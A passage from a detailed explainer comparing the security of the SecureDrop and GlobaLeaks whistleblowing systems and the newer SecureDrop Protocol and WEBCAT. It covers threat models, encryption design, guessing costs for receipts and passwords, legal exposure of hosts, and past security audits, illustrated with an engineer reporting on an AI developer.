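An intruder who controls the running server can watch each codename, message and file as it arrives, and can change the software to save copies. If he breaks in on 1 June, he can read anything still in memory and whatever sources send from then on, but not the documents that the server encrypted in May. If a source who wrote in May logs in again, though, the intruder gets her codename, which lets him read any replies she hasn't deleted.

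The Freedom of the Press Foundation once warned newsrooms about a software flaw that could have given an attacker this kind of access. According to The Intercept, the attacker could have read documents in memory before the server encrypted them. The foundation thought it extremely unlikely that anyone had used the flaw, but still recommended that newsrooms with nation-state adversaries reinstall SecureDrop. The Intercept set up a new server.

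The other machines matter too, because some hold the private key and others give access to the Application Server. SecureDrop's *Keeping the Workstation secure* says to store the Workstation in a locked room because it contains the key and decrypted submissions.

| What the attacker controls | What he gets | What he still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Application Server, while running | Codenames, messages and files as they arrive | The key to submissions already stored |
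| Monitor Server | Logs and alerts, the power to suppress alerts, and a possible route to the Application Server | Codenames and submissions, unless that route works |
| Administrator's Tails drive, passwords and two-factor device | Logins for both servers, and so everything the Application Server sees | The key to submissions already stored |
| Journalist's Tails drive, passwords and two-factor device | Encrypted submissions, and the power to delete them or write to sources | The key to those submissions |
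| Secure Viewing Station, while in use | The private key and any decrypted files on it | An internet connection for sending them out |
| SecureDrop Workstation, with the barriers between virtual machines broken | The private key, decrypted files and an internet connection | Sources' codenames |

An attacker who combines the access described in two of these rows can learn far more than with either alone. If he copies encrypted submissions from the server this year and steals the private key next year, he can read all of them, because the newsroom uses the same key for every source. SecureDrop lets a small newsroom use one Qubes laptop for both administration and journalism, which saves money but puts the server logins and the private key on the same computer, separated only by the barriers between virtual machines.

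### Why the servers stay in the building

The Application Server handles submissions as readable text, so whoever hosts it could read them. If a newspaper rented the server from a cloud company, a court could order that company to copy the server's memory or record new uploads, and could forbid it to tell the newspaper. The SecureDrop project traces its design to American leak prosecutions in which the authorities secretly obtained records from email and phone providers.

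For the same reason, several newsrooms cannot share one SecureDrop. The organisation running it would be a third party and could receive a legal order without the newsrooms finding out. Each newsroom therefore has to buy, house and maintain its own servers, however few documents it receives.

A newspaper that keeps the servers in its own building at least learns that someone wants the data. Myers adds that serving a warrant on the New York Times, or even a county newspaper, attracts far more attention than serving one on a data centre. According to the Tow Center's account of the legal case for SecureDrop, the prospect of a public fight might deter the government from issuing a subpoena. Even if the newspaper fought for years and lost, it might have very little to hand over.

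That argument works best for a subpoena, which a newspaper can challenge before it complies. Officers with a search warrant can seize the machines before anyone challenges the warrant, as the FBI did at Hannah Natanson's home. Keeping the servers in the newsroom lets the newspaper know about a search, but it doesn't prevent one or stop a hacker from breaking in over the internet.

The rule also assumes that the operator is willing to fight legal orders. A large newspaper with its own lawyers benefits a lot from it, while a small nonprofit might have to comply with the first order it receives. The end-to-end redesign by Berra and colleagues is meant to make off-site hosting safe.

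### The cost in money and staff

The software is free, and SecureDrop estimates that the recommended hardware costs $2,200 to $2,400. That estimate still includes USB sticks and an air-gapped computer, so it may not match the current set-up. The new Workstation needs a Qubes-compatible laptop with at least 32 GB of memory, which many office laptops don't have.

Staff time is the bigger commitment. The newsroom needs an administrator who is comfortable with Linux. Installing the servers takes at least a day, and SecureDrop suggests setting aside a week to finish and test everything. Each Workstation takes another four to six hours to set up, and each journalist needs at least a day of training to use the system well. A newsroom with one administrator, two Workstations and three journalists would therefore spend about nine working days of staff time before receiving its first document, not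 counting the trainer's time. The Freedom of the Press Foundation offers small news organisations free on-site help if they pay for the travel.

After that, someone has to keep checking the inbox, which all the journalists share. SecureDrop recommends putting one to three people in charge of it, agreeing who answers each source, and training a backup administrator for when the main one is on holiday. If the only person who knows the system leaves, the site may go on accepting documents that nobody reads.

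## How GlobaLeaks encrypts a report, and what the operator's settings change

GlobaLeaks needs much less equipment than SecureDrop. It runs on a single server, and recipients can read reports in an ordinary browser. It also leaves more decisions to the operator, who chooses whether sources must use Tor, whether an administrator can unlock reports, how long the server keeps them, and whether other organisations share that server.

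### From the form to the stored report

GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol* describes a chain of keys, each of which unlocks the next. Ongaro and Fiorillo (2026), in *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?*, quote the code of version 5.0.94, which shows what the browser does and what the server does. If the engineer reports to a regulator that has two investigators as recipients, the steps are these:

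1. Before any report arrives, each investigator follows an activation link and chooses a password. The server generates a key pair for her and locks the private key with a secret derived from the password. Until she has logged in once, she has no keys and can't receive reports.
2. The engineer fills in the form and attaches her file. Her browser generates her 16-digit receipt, runs it through a deliberately slow function and sends the result to the server.
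3. The server generates a key pair for the engineer and locks her private key with that result.
4. The server generates another key pair for this report alone. It encrypts one copy of the report's private key for each investigator and one for the engineer.
5. The server encrypts her answers and attachments, and any later comments, so that only the report's private key can open them.

When an investigator logs in, her password unlocks her private key. That key unlocks her copy of the report's key, which unlocks the report. To add a third investigator, the server only has to encrypt one more copy of the report's key, however large the attachments are.

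The cryptography comes mostly from Libsodium, an open-source library:

- Sealed boxes encrypt data with someone's public key.
- Secret boxes lock the private keys with a secret derived from a password or receipt.
- Secret streams encrypt attachments and add about 5% of random padding, which hides a file's exact size on the disk.
- Argon2id is the slow function that turns a password or receipt into a key, and GlobaLeaks sets it to take about one second and 128 MB of memory.

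### What the server can read

In the code that Ongaro and Fiorillo quote, the browser sends the answers as readable text inside the Tor or HTTPS connection, and the server encrypts them before saving them. GlobaLeaks therefore uses server-side encryption, as SecureDrop does. Generating the keys on the server doesn't require this, because the server could send the report's public key to the browser and receive only ciphertext. GlobaLeaks' threat model describes communication as "encrypted end-to-end with the GlobaLeaks platform", but this covers only the connection between the browser and the server. While an attachment is uploading, the server encrypts the temporary file with a key that it holds only in memory, so the readable version never reaches the disk.

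GlobaLeaks differs more from SecureDrop when a recipient reads a report, because it decrypts the report on the server. A SecureDrop journalist decrypts it on her own machine with a key that the server never holds. When a GlobaLeaks investigator logs in, her browser sends the key derived from her password, and the server uses it to unlock her private key. According to GlobaLeaks' *Application security*, the server then keeps her private key encrypted between requests, and only her browser has the session key that decrypts it. Someone who copies the server's memory between requests should therefore not find a usable key.

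An intruder who controls the running server can wait for a recipient to log in and then copy her private key. If he breaks in on 1 June and she logs in on 2 June, he can open every report she is allowed to read, including those that arrived in May. With SecureDrop, he could not read the May reports.

PGP encryption, which is optional and off by default, does not close this gap. Version 4 kept PGP for email notifications and attachments alongside the newer encryption model (GlobaLeaks, 2020). A recipient who turns PGP on receives files that only her own PGP key can open, which is useful for carrying them to an offline computer. But the server encrypts each file with PGP when she downloads it, so it handles the readable file first.

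Someone who steals the disk or a backup is in a weaker position than the intruder. They get encrypted reports, encrypted keys and a readable date for each report's latest update, which the server uses to filter the list of reports. To read anything else, they have to guess a receipt or a password.

### Guessing a receipt

A receipt has 16 random digits, which gives 10¹⁶ possibilities. Guessing one is about as hard as predicting 53 coin tosses (log₂ 10¹⁶ ≈ 53.2), compared with about 90 for a SecureDrop codename. The project chose digits so that a receipt would look like a phone number and be easier to hide, although international phone numbers have at most 15 digits. *Report of Security Audit of GlobaLeaks*, an early audit by Wilcox, Wilcox-O'Hearn and colleagues, listed receipts as vulnerable to guessing.

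Guessing through the website is impractical because the server makes a client wait up to 60 seconds after repeated failures, but someone who steals the database can guess as fast as their computers allow.

Receipts have the same salting problem as SecureDrop's codenames, so GlobaLeaks uses one salt for all the sources who write to an organisation. The thief can run Argon2id once on a guess and compare the result with every live receipt at that organisation. If there are N of them, the average number of guesses before the first hit is about

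10¹⁶ / (N + 1).

With 100 live reports, opening any one of them would take about 10¹⁴ guesses, or roughly 3 million processor-years at one second per guess. Opening one particular report, such as the engineer's, would take about 160 million processor-years on average.

These figures, including the estimate of 3 million processor-years, would be far too high if the thief had a faster way to check a guess, but the login hash does not provide one. GlobaLeaks moved password hashing into the browser in version 5.0.44, and in the 5.0.94 code the login hash of a new receipt is the SHA-256 hash of the key that Argon2id produced. SHA-256 is very fast, but the thief still has to run the full Argon2id computation for each guess, because guessing the 256-bit key directly is infeasible. GlobaLeaks still describes the login hash as using weaker Argon2id settings than the encryption keys, which would make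 it the easier target, but the 5.0.94 code does not do this for new receipts.

That one second matters a lot. With an ordinary fast hash, the thief might make a trillion guesses a second and get his first hit in under two minutes. With Argon2id, he would need about four months even at ten million guesses a second. Very few organisations have the processors and memory to guess at that rate, though a large AI developer might. It would first have to steal the regulator's database, which would be a serious crime and unlikely to be worth the risk for one leak.

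A receipt is much easier to guess when part of it is exposed. If the thief also finds a note with the first ten digits of the engineer's receipt, a million possibilities remain, and one processor could try them all in less than 12 days.

The investigators' passwords are probably an easier target. Each is salted separately and put through the same slow function, but people choose their own passwords, and one password opens every report its owner can read. "Regulator2026!" counts as strong under the rules in GlobaLeaks' documentation because it has 14 characters, at least 12 of them different, and includes capitals, lowercase letters, digits and a symbol. A thief who tried a hundred million likely passwords on 1,000 processors would finish in about 28 hours. Two-factor login doesn't help, because the code from the investigator's phone isn't used to encrypt her key. The project recommends a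 password manager that generates random passphrases, and an operator worried about stolen backups ought to require one.

### Tor or an ordinary browser

By default, a source can reach GlobaLeaks through its onion service or its ordinary website. The site shows which one she is using, and the operator can require Tor. Ongaro and Fiorillo found that two network ports in version 5.0.94 stayed open to ordinary browsers, so an operator requiring Tor had to block those ports separately.

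GlobaLeaks' threat model gives examples of both choices. In the example of a media outlet, sources are expected to use Tor and be anonymous. In the example of a citizen media project on less dangerous subjects, sources can be confidential and use ordinary browsers, because more people will then report. A regulator could make the same argument, since many people who might report a safety problem have never used Tor, and some would give up if they had to install it.

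GlobaLeaks tries to limit the traces a source leaves when she uses an ordinary browser. It leaves her network address and browser details out of its access log, though it records them for logged-in recipients. The page's address stays the same when she moves from the home page to the form, so her browser history shows only a visit to the home page. The project warns that this can't guarantee protection against a forensic examination of her computer.

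GlobaLeaks can't hide the visit from the employer's network either. The project acknowledges that sources, recipients and administrators produce different traffic patterns, which an observer can tell apart without decrypting anything. An employer that records the engineer's connection could therefore conclude that she filed a report, even if her browser history doesn't show the visit. GlobaLeaks doesn't protect against this traffic analysis, but the project suggests using Tor with pluggable transports, which disguise Tor traffic as something else.

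A reverse proxy can undo more of the protection. This server sits in front of a website and is often run by an outside company to filter out attacks. If the proxy decrypts HTTPS traffic for inspection, it has access to both the source's network address and her report in readable form. GlobaLeaks discourages operators from using one, but an agency's IT department may put every public website behind the same filtering service without considering the reporting form.

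The engineer can avoid the proxy by using the onion address in Tor Browser. But unlike a SecureDrop source, she has to leave JavaScript on, because GlobaLeaks runs as a program in her browser.

### Who can unlock a report

If every recipient forgets their password, only the source can read the reports. To guard against this, GlobaLeaks gives each user a recovery key to print and keep somewhere safe, and offers optional key escrow.

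When an administrator turns on escrow, the server generates an escrow key and assigns it to her. It then saves an extra copy of every key in the system, encrypted so that an administrator with the escrow key can open it. She can then reset a recipient's password without losing the data, and can give other administrators the same ability. GlobaLeaks recommends escrow to operators who worry about lost passwords, but advises against it where only recipients should be able to read reports.

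With escrow on, the engineer also has to trust the administrator. The threat model assumes that administrators don't have direct access to reports, but escrow lets an administrator get access by resetting an investigator's password. Anyone who bribes or compels the administrator, or steals the administrator's login, can get access the same way. If the administrator works for a hosting company, a court could order that company to open the reports without involving the investigators.

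A regulator with several investigators needs escrow less. Each investigator has their own copy of a report's key, so if one forgets their password, the report is still readable as long as another can log in. Two recipients with printed recovery keys would be enough to prevent most accidental loss of access. Escrow makes more sense for a small charity where one person reads every report and might fall ill.

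### How long reports stay, and who shares the server

GlobaLeaks deletes reports after 90 days by default. If a regulator receives one report a day, about 90 will be on the server at any time. Extending the period to two years would raise that to about 730. A thief who cracks one investigator's password could then read up to eight times as many reports. A guessed receipt would also be about eight times as likely to work, because it could match any of 730 reports.

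But 90 days is short for an investigation of an AI developer, and the receipt expires along with the report. An investigator who has a question for the engineer in the fifth month can no longer ask it through the system. The regulator could extend the period for everyone, or download the report and store it elsewhere. GlobaLeaks doesn't protect anything outside the platform, so the security of a downloaded report depends on the regulator's own file storage.

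Deletion may also be incomplete. The server overwrites each deleted file three times, but Vink, Pronchery and Bointon (2019), in *Penetration Test Report*, judged that this kind of overwriting may have little or no effect on most modern systems, whose storage often writes new data to a different place. Any remnants of an attachment should at least be encrypted. Backups are a bigger problem because the standard backup command copies everything, including reports and locked keys. If the operator keeps backups for a year, a report deleted after 90 days stays in them for many more months.

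One GlobaLeaks server can also host sites for many organisations, called tenants. Each has its own users, forms and receipt salt, so a guess against one organisation's receipts can't be reused against another's. Sharing a server is convenient for small public bodies that couldn't run one themselves. As with a shared SecureDrop, the host could receive a secret legal order. An intruder who controls the shared server can read new reports to every organisation on it. The separation between tenants depends on the software having no serious flaws, and auditors have found some in earlier versions.

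### Metadata and notifications

GlobaLeaks keeps the metadata in attachments by default because the project considers it part of the evidence. An investigator may need the creation date of an evaluation report to show that the company knew about a result before it released a model. But the file's author field may also contain the name of the engineer submitting it, and she might not know it is there.

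This matters most if the investigator passes the file on. GlobaLeaks advises recipients to clean files before sharing them, or to print them and hand over paper copies. Printing removes hidden fields, but a watermark in the visible page can survive it. If the regulator needs the company's response, describing the document to the company would be safer than sending a copy.

The browser alters voice messages before uploading them. It breaks the recording into frequency bands and rebuilds the speech artificially, which discards the speaker's natural pitch but keeps their pace and rhythm. GlobaLeaks therefore rates this as effective against human listeners but only moderately effective against a well-informed attacker, so the engineer would do better to type.

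Email notifications of new reports can leave another record, because they may show the regulator's mail provider roughly when each one arrived. PGP can hide the text of the email but not the time it was sent. SecureDrop's daily email reveals less about timing because it covers 24 hours.

### The same software at two regulators

Two imaginary regulators install the same version of GlobaLeaks. Regulator A requires Tor, leaves escrow off, keeps reports for 90 days and runs its own server. Its three investigators have printed their recovery keys. Regulator B also has three investigators. It allows ordinary browsers, keeps reports for two years and rents space on a server shared with 40 other organisations, behind a filtering service that decrypts HTTPS. Two administrators at the hosting company hold the escrow key.

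The engineer uses Tor Browser for A and an ordinary browser for B:

| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives her network address | Nobody at the regulator | The filtering service, which may log it |
| Who could read the report as it arrives | Anyone who controls the regulator's server | Anyone who controls the shared server or the filtering service |
| Who can unlock the stored report, besides her | Three investigators | Three investigators and two administrators |
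| What happens if all the investigators lose their passwords and recovery keys | The regulator can no longer read the report | An administrator can restore access |
| Reports on the server, at one a day | About 90 | About 730 |
| Who might receive a legal order for the data | The regulator | The regulator, the host or the filtering company |

B is easier to use and less likely to lose a report, so it may be a sensible choice for a complaint about a late invoice. It is much worse for a leaked evaluation report, because two outside companies could help to identify the engineer or read what she sent. She could hide her network address and avoid the filtering service by using Tor Browser and B's onion address, but the administrators could still unlock her report.

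Both regulators could truthfully tell her that they use GlobaLeaks and encrypt every report. The site would show her whether she was connected through Tor. She would have to check the privacy policy for the operator's decision about escrow, which GlobaLeaks advises operators to record there.

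## Encrypting before the server: the SecureDrop Protocol

SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks both encrypt the engineer's report on the server, so she has to trust whoever controls that server. SecureDrop therefore rules out servers rented from a cloud company, and a small nonprofit may not be able to afford its own.

Berra and colleagues designed the SecureDrop Protocol so that newsrooms could use rented servers safely. They worry mainly that someone could force the cloud company to reveal what it holds. If the engineer's browser encrypts the report before sending it, the company has only ciphertext to reveal. Myers, who worked on the design, also wants to protect newsrooms outside the United States, which can't rely on the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. He adds that American newsrooms could use the extra protection too.

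### Why not Signal?

Signal already encrypts messages end to end, and many journalists use it. One of Myers's predecessors built a prototype that ran Signal's protocol inside SecureDrop, but it was a poor fit for a source who has to stay anonymous and leave nothing on her computer.

Signal users need an account, which they register with a phone number. Their phones also have to store a lot of information, called state, between messages. *The Double Ratchet Algorithm* (Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt, 2025) explains that the two phones derive a new key for every message, so that nobody can calculate earlier keys from later ones. A thief who copies today's keys therefore can't use them to decrypt a message he intercepted last month. But each phone has to store its current keys and update them as the conversation goes on.

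A SecureDrop source can't save data on her laptop from one visit to the next. Tor Browser erases the session when she closes it, so that a search of the laptop finds no trace of the visit. When she comes back, she has only her codename. This is a problem for Messaging Layer Security, a standard for encrypted group chats, because it requires each user's device to store keys between sessions.

Myers's team considered encrypting the state with the codename and storing it on the server. This would have protected the contents, but the file's existence would still have revealed information. A messaging company with millions of users can store such files without revealing much, but a SecureDrop may have one or two users a day. A new file would therefore indicate a new source, and changes to it would show when the source returned. An employer that learned those times could compare them with its own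 record of who had used Tor.

The team therefore wrote its own stateless protocol, meaning that the source stores nothing except her codename.

### From a codename to a conversation

The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Struct Source*, part of the documentation for the protocol's code, sets out most of what the source's browser does. A conversation between the engineer and a newsroom goes like this:

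1. Before she arrives, the foundation signs the newsroom's public signing key, and the newsroom signs each journalist's. Each journalist then signs her own encryption keys, including a supply of one-time keys, and uploads the public halves to the server.
2. The engineer gets a random codename. Her browser puts it through Argon2id, the slow function that GlobaLeaks also uses, to make a master key. From the master key it derives three private keys: one for messages, one for metadata and one for finding replies.
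3. Her browser downloads the newsroom's and journalists' public keys and checks every signature.
4. It pads her message to disguise the length, adds the public keys a journalist will need for a reply, and encrypts a separate copy for each journalist.
5. A journalist finds her copy on the server, downloads it and decrypts it on her own computer.
6. She encrypts a reply with the engineer's public keys and uploads it.
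7. The engineer returns and types her codename. Her browser recreates the same three private keys, finds the reply and decrypts it. When she closes the browser, the keys disappear again.

The signatures in steps 1 and 3 stop a server from substituting its own public key for a journalist's. Snowden had to ask someone to post a key's fingerprint on Twitter, but the engineer's browser would make the equivalent check automatically. The check works only if her browser has a genuine copy of the foundation's key. Anyone who stole the foundation's private signing key and controlled a newsroom's server could invent journalists and read what she sent them.

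One-time keys address a weakness in the current SecureDrop, where one private key decrypts every submission a newsroom has ever received. Once a journalist has read the engineer's message and deleted its one-time private key, police who seize her laptop can't decrypt an old copy of the ciphertext.

Replies don't get this protection. The engineer's keys come from her codename and never change, so someone who copies an encrypted reply this year and finds her codename next year can read it. Signal protects replies better because it keeps state on the user's device. Doing without that state seems a good trade for a source who is more worried about a search of her own laptop.

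### Two kinds of encryption at once

An intelligence agency could copy a newsroom's ciphertext now and keep it until someone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's public-key encryption. The source might still need to stay anonymous then. Berra and colleagues therefore use hybrid encryption, which combines an established method with one designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker has to break both, so if the newer method turns out to have a flaw, the older one still protects the message against ordinary computers.

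The protocol encrypts even the sender's public key before it reaches the server. A journalist needs that key to decrypt a message and check that it came from the same source as before, but if the key were sent unencrypted, the server could use it to link a source's messages. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *metadata.rs* encrypts the key with X-Wing, which combines the established X25519 with the quantum-resistant ML-KEM. The journalist decrypts the sender's key, then uses it to decrypt the message.

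The IETF's *HPKE Authenticated Modes* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes a transitional arrangement in which message secrecy is protected against quantum computers but verifying the sender still relies on older mathematics. That is a reasonable compromise for leaks, because a quantum computer built in 2040 can't be used to forge a message in 2026.

### Finding a message without an account

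An ordinary email server can identify the engineer's messages because she logs in. If there are no accounts, the simplest solution would be to let every visitor download every message and try to decrypt them all. Myers rejects this because any stranger could then count a newsroom's messages, and an intelligence agency could copy them every day.

Instead, the server sends out a fixed number of small encrypted clues. Each real clue contains the ID of one message, and only that message's recipient can decrypt the clue. The recipient then uses the ID to request the message from the server.

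The method relies on Diffie–Hellman, a way for two people to calculate the same secret without sending it. It uses the fact that computing gˣ is easy, while recovering x from the result is impractical in a suitable number system. The fetching works as follows:

- The engineer has a private fetching key f and a public one, F = gᶠ. A journalist receives F inside her first message.
- For each reply, the journalist's computer picks a random x and uploads two values with the message: X = gˣ and Z = Fˣ.
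- When anyone asks for clues, the server picks a new random r for that request. For each message it calculates K = Zʳ, encrypts the message's ID with K, and sends the encrypted ID along with C = Xʳ.
- The engineer's browser calculates Cᶠ for each clue. If the message is hers, the result equals K, because both are g multiplied by itself x × r × f times, and she can decrypt the ID.

*reSecure Drop protocol*, a developer's walk-through of the 2024 design, illustrates the arithmetic with g = 5, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The same numbers work for three messages. Suppose the engineer's private key is f = 6, so F = 5⁶ = 8. Message B is for her, while A and C are for other people. The server picks r = 7.

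| Message | X and Z on the server | K = Zʳ, which locks the ID | C = Xʳ, sent to the engineer | Her result, C⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 20 | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| B | 4 and 2 | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| C | 16 and 3 | 2 | 18 | 8 |

Only the result for B matches the key that encrypted the ID, so she can decrypt that ID and no other. The server did the same calculation for all three messages and sent her the same clues it would have sent anyone else.

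The server could try every possible f when the numbers are this small, but with the numbers used in practice, matching Z to X and a particular F would mean solving the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The server therefore can't tell which journalist a message is for, even though the journalists' fetching keys are public.

The number of clues must stay the same no matter how many messages are waiting. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *primitives.rs* sets it at 10, so a server with three messages would add seven decoys. Myers uses a more realistic 500 in his explanation, since 10 would be too few for a newsroom with 40 unread messages. The server makes new clues for each request, so a stranger who asks every hour can't tell whether anything has arrived.

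Someone who controls the server learns more than the stranger does. He can count the stored messages and see when each one arrives. If a visitor asks for message B at 3:05 and somebody uploads a new message at 3:12, he can see both events and may guess that the same person was behind them. The system still relies on Tor to hide who that person is. The fetching keys in the code are ordinary Diffie–Hellman keys, without the quantum-resistant layer, so an attacker with a quantum computer might be able to work out which old clues were for which journalist. He still couldn't read the messages.

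### What an intruder or a court would find

Under the new protocol, an intruder who took over the running server would get only encrypted messages and their arrival times, unless he changed the code the site sends to browsers.

The server wouldn't need a list of hashed codenames either. If a reply was waiting, a thief could still test a guessed codename by turning it into a fetching key f and checking whether Xᶠ equals Z. As with the hashes, this would help him only if he already had part of the codename.

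The protocol is also designed to leave less evidence of what a source wrote. If the engineer signed her messages digitally, anyone with her public key could verify that she, or someone with her private key, had written them. Deniable authentication avoids this by using a secret that both she and the journalist can calculate. The journalist knows she didn't write a message herself, so she can tell it came from the same source as before. But she can't use cryptography to prove that to a court, because she could have produced an identical message. Berra and colleagues call this message-level deniability, and say that it and statelessness leave less incriminating evidence than existing systems do.

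In practice, deniability may not help much. The agents who searched Hannah Natanson's home photographed the messages on her laptop, and a court might well believe such photographs without cryptographic proof. Statelessness probably helps the engineer more, because investigators who take her laptop would have no message history to photograph.

### What the proofs cover

Berra and colleagues analysed the protocol with two kinds of proof. For one, they used Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule, on the assumption that the encryption itself can't be broken. The attacker in such a model can read, block, replay and invent network messages. Researchers can also give the attacker particular keys to find out which rules still hold after those keys leak.

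Game-based proofs examine what is inside the box. In a typical game, an attacker chooses two messages, a challenger encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. His advantage is

|probability of a correct guess − ½|,

so it is zero if he can only toss a coin. The proof shows that anyone with a meaningful advantage could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. A game about anonymity can use two possible recipients in place of the two messages.

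Berra and colleagues conclude that their protocol gives strong anonymity guarantees. Like all such results, theirs assumes that the underlying mathematical problems are hard to solve and that the software follows the design. The proofs don't protect the engineer if her employer records her screen, if someone matches the timing of her Tor traffic, or if only six people had the document.

The analysis has already turned up mistakes in earlier drafts. In September 2024, Luca Maier, posting on the project's issue tracker as lumaier (2024), described an attack that becomes possible if a journalist's signing key leaks. Suppose the engineer writes to a reporter at one newspaper. The attacker has that reporter's signing key and uses it to sign an encryption key belonging to a reporter at a different newspaper. The engineer's browser accepts the key, and the wrong reporter receives a message that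 seems to be meant for him. An attacker with the signing key could do more harm by signing his own encryption key and reading the engineer's messages. But the mix-up is easy to miss when people check a design only for whether an outsider can decrypt anything.

Felix Linker, another of the researchers, reported more problems with a later specification in *Issues in SecureDrop Protocol Specification*. One was that the foundation signed the newsroom's key but nobody checked the signature. Software written to that specification might have accepted a fake newsroom from a malicious server. The code now checks the signature and returns an error if it is invalid.

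### What has changed since 2024

The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Introducing SecureDrop Protocol* announced the design in 2024. Its main aims, end-to-end encryption without accounts and a server that can't track the flow of messages, haven't changed. Maier's master's thesis, finished in January 2025, proved that the protocol could meet its goals with some improvements. The team then replaced parts of its own cryptography with more standard components that others have studied for longer, and added the hybrid encryption. In November 2025, Myers and Linker presented some of the changes at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Security analysis of SecureDrop Protocol presented at IETF 124*.

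The protocol moves work from the server to the browser, and Berra and colleagues found its performance practical when they tested it in a browser setting. The sizes in the code make this plausible. An encrypted ID takes about 44 bytes and the value C another 32, so 500 clues take up around 38 kilobytes, less than many photographs on a news site. The engineer's browser does one Diffie–Hellman calculation per clue. Each takes a modern laptop well under a millisecond, so checking all 500 should take less than half a second, which is often less than the delay Tor adds.

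### Who checks the code in the browser?

The new protocol needs JavaScript, which the current SecureDrop asks sources to switch off. The code comes from the website the engineer is visiting, so she still has to trust the server.

The proofs apply only if the source's browser runs the protocol they describe, so they don't rule out an attack that changes the submission page. Suppose a court orders a cloud company to alter a newspaper's submission site for one afternoon. The altered page encrypts an engineer's report correctly but also sends her codename to the police, and nothing looks different on her screen.

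The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The long and winding road to safe browser-based cryptography* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem that also affects WhatsApp Web and Proton Mail. Signal's phone app is less exposed because the phone installs a signed version instead of downloading the program again for every conversation.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation's proposed solution is WEBCAT (Web-based Code Assurance and Transparency). The foundation's *Introducing WEBCAT* says verifiable browser code is "on the critical path" for the redesigned SecureDrop. That seems right, since a newsroom that moved to a rented server without it would give the hosting company a way to read future submissions.

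According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's code page for *Web-based Code Assurance and Transparency (WEBCAT)*, the developers sign each release and record the signatures in a public log. They also publish a policy that lists their signing keys and sets how many must sign, such as any two of three. The newsroom then enrols its web address under that policy. A small group of trusted organisations checks each enrolment and produces a daily list of all enrolled sites, which browsers download.

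When the engineer visits an enrolled site, her browser checks the site's policy against its own copy of the list, then checks the code against the policy. If the code doesn't match, the browser blocks it. The cloud company in the example could still take the site offline, but it couldn't secretly substitute a page that steals codenames.

An attacker who stole enough of the developers' keys could sign a malicious version, but would still have to record the signature in the public log, where the developers might notice a release they hadn't made. WEBCAT can't detect malicious code or bugs in a signed release, so somebody has to watch the log and read the code.

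It also protects only enrolled sites. If someone sends the engineer to an imitation site with a different address, her browser finds no entry for it and checks nothing. She would have to notice that the usual confirmation was missing.

WEBCAT is also difficult to get to sources because it currently works as a Firefox extension. The Tor Project advises against adding extensions to Tor Browser, because an unusual browser is easier to recognise, and installing a special tool for whistleblowing sites would leave the kind of evidence that SecureDrop is designed to avoid. WEBCAT will be much more useful to the engineer if Tor Browser includes it for everyone. A Tor Project developer has helped with the work.

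GlobaLeaks could use WEBCAT too, and the foundation has set up a demonstration. WEBCAT would stop an intruder from changing the GlobaLeaks program in a source's browser. The GlobaLeaks server would still receive her report in readable form, because verifying the browser's code doesn't change where the encryption happens.

### How far it has got

In late 2026, newsrooms still use the older design. SecureDrop's July manual describes a server that encrypts submissions after receiving them, and Berra and colleagues wrote the same month that work to integrate the new protocol would begin in 2026. Parts of the code are unfinished. According to a note in the code, the function that creates a source's codename is for testing only, and the real version must generate a sufficiently random phrase and show it to the source.

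WEBCAT is at a similar stage. The Freedom of the Press Foundation aimed to release an alpha, an early version for public testing, in December 2025. It has since released the alpha, as announced in *Help SecureDrop test WEBCAT alpha*. The code page carries a warning not to use WEBCAT in production.

A nonprofit that wants to receive leaks from AI companies therefore can't yet rent a cheap server and rely on the new protocol.

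## What independent audits found

The engineer can't check tens of thousands of lines of code before she sends her report, so she must rely on people who have. A security audit is a time-limited search by an outside team for weaknesses in software or its installation. SecureDrop's policy is to commission one before it ships major changes. GlobaLeaks' *Security audits* sets a target of at least one every two years, if someone funds it.

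The audits varied widely in effort. Four testers from the security firm Cure53 spent ten days on an early version of GlobaLeaks (Heiderich, Heyes and colleagues, *Pentest-Report Globaleaks 06.2013*, 2013). Trail of Bits' *SecureDrop* (2020) records eight weeks of work, which the findings suggest was on the Qubes laptop. The firm 7ASecurity spent 52 working days on its audit (Aranguren, Ortiz and colleagues, *Pentest Report*, 2024), and the German firm X41 D-Sec had 16 person-days (Femmer and Sesterhenn, *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application*, 2026).

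Auditors grade a weakness by how much damage it could do and how easily someone could exploit it. They usually add "hardening" or "informational" points, which are extra precautions against attacks that would need some other flaw first. A dash in the table means the project's own list of audits gives no figure.

| System | Year | Auditor | What they examined | Effort | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
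| SecureDrop | 2013 | University of Washington team with Bruce Schneier | Its predecessor, DeadDrop/Strongbox | 30 hours on installation alone | Mostly procedural problems |
| SecureDrop | 2013 | Cure53 | Mainly the web application | – | – |
| SecureDrop | 2014 | iSEC Partners | Whole system | – | – |
| SecureDrop | 2015 | iSEC Partners | Configuration and application | – | 1 medium, 2 low, 7 informational |
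| SecureDrop | 2018 | Leviathan Security | Whole system | – | – |
| SecureDrop | 2020 | Trail of Bits | Workstation | 8 weeks | 1 high, 6 medium, 7 low, 12 informational |
| SecureDrop | 2024 | 7ASecurity | Servers, installation, update system | 52 working days | 1 medium, 2 low, 15 hardening |
| SecureDrop | 2026 | X41 D-Sec | New journalist application and Workstation | 16 person-days | 1 medium, 3 low, 26 informational |
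| GlobaLeaks | 2013 | iSEC Partners | Architecture | – | – |
| GlobaLeaks | 2013 | Cure53 | Web application | 10 days, 4 testers | 1 critical, 4 medium, 12 lesser points |
| GlobaLeaks | 2014 | Least Authority | Source code | – | – |
| GlobaLeaks | 2018 | Subgraph | Whole system | – | – |
| GlobaLeaks | 2019 | Radically Open Security | Encryption, separation of hosted organisations, whole system | – | – |
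| GlobaLeaks | 2022 | Radically Open Security | Server code, browser program, working practices | – | – |
| GlobaLeaks | 2024 | ISGroup | Attacks from the network | – | – |
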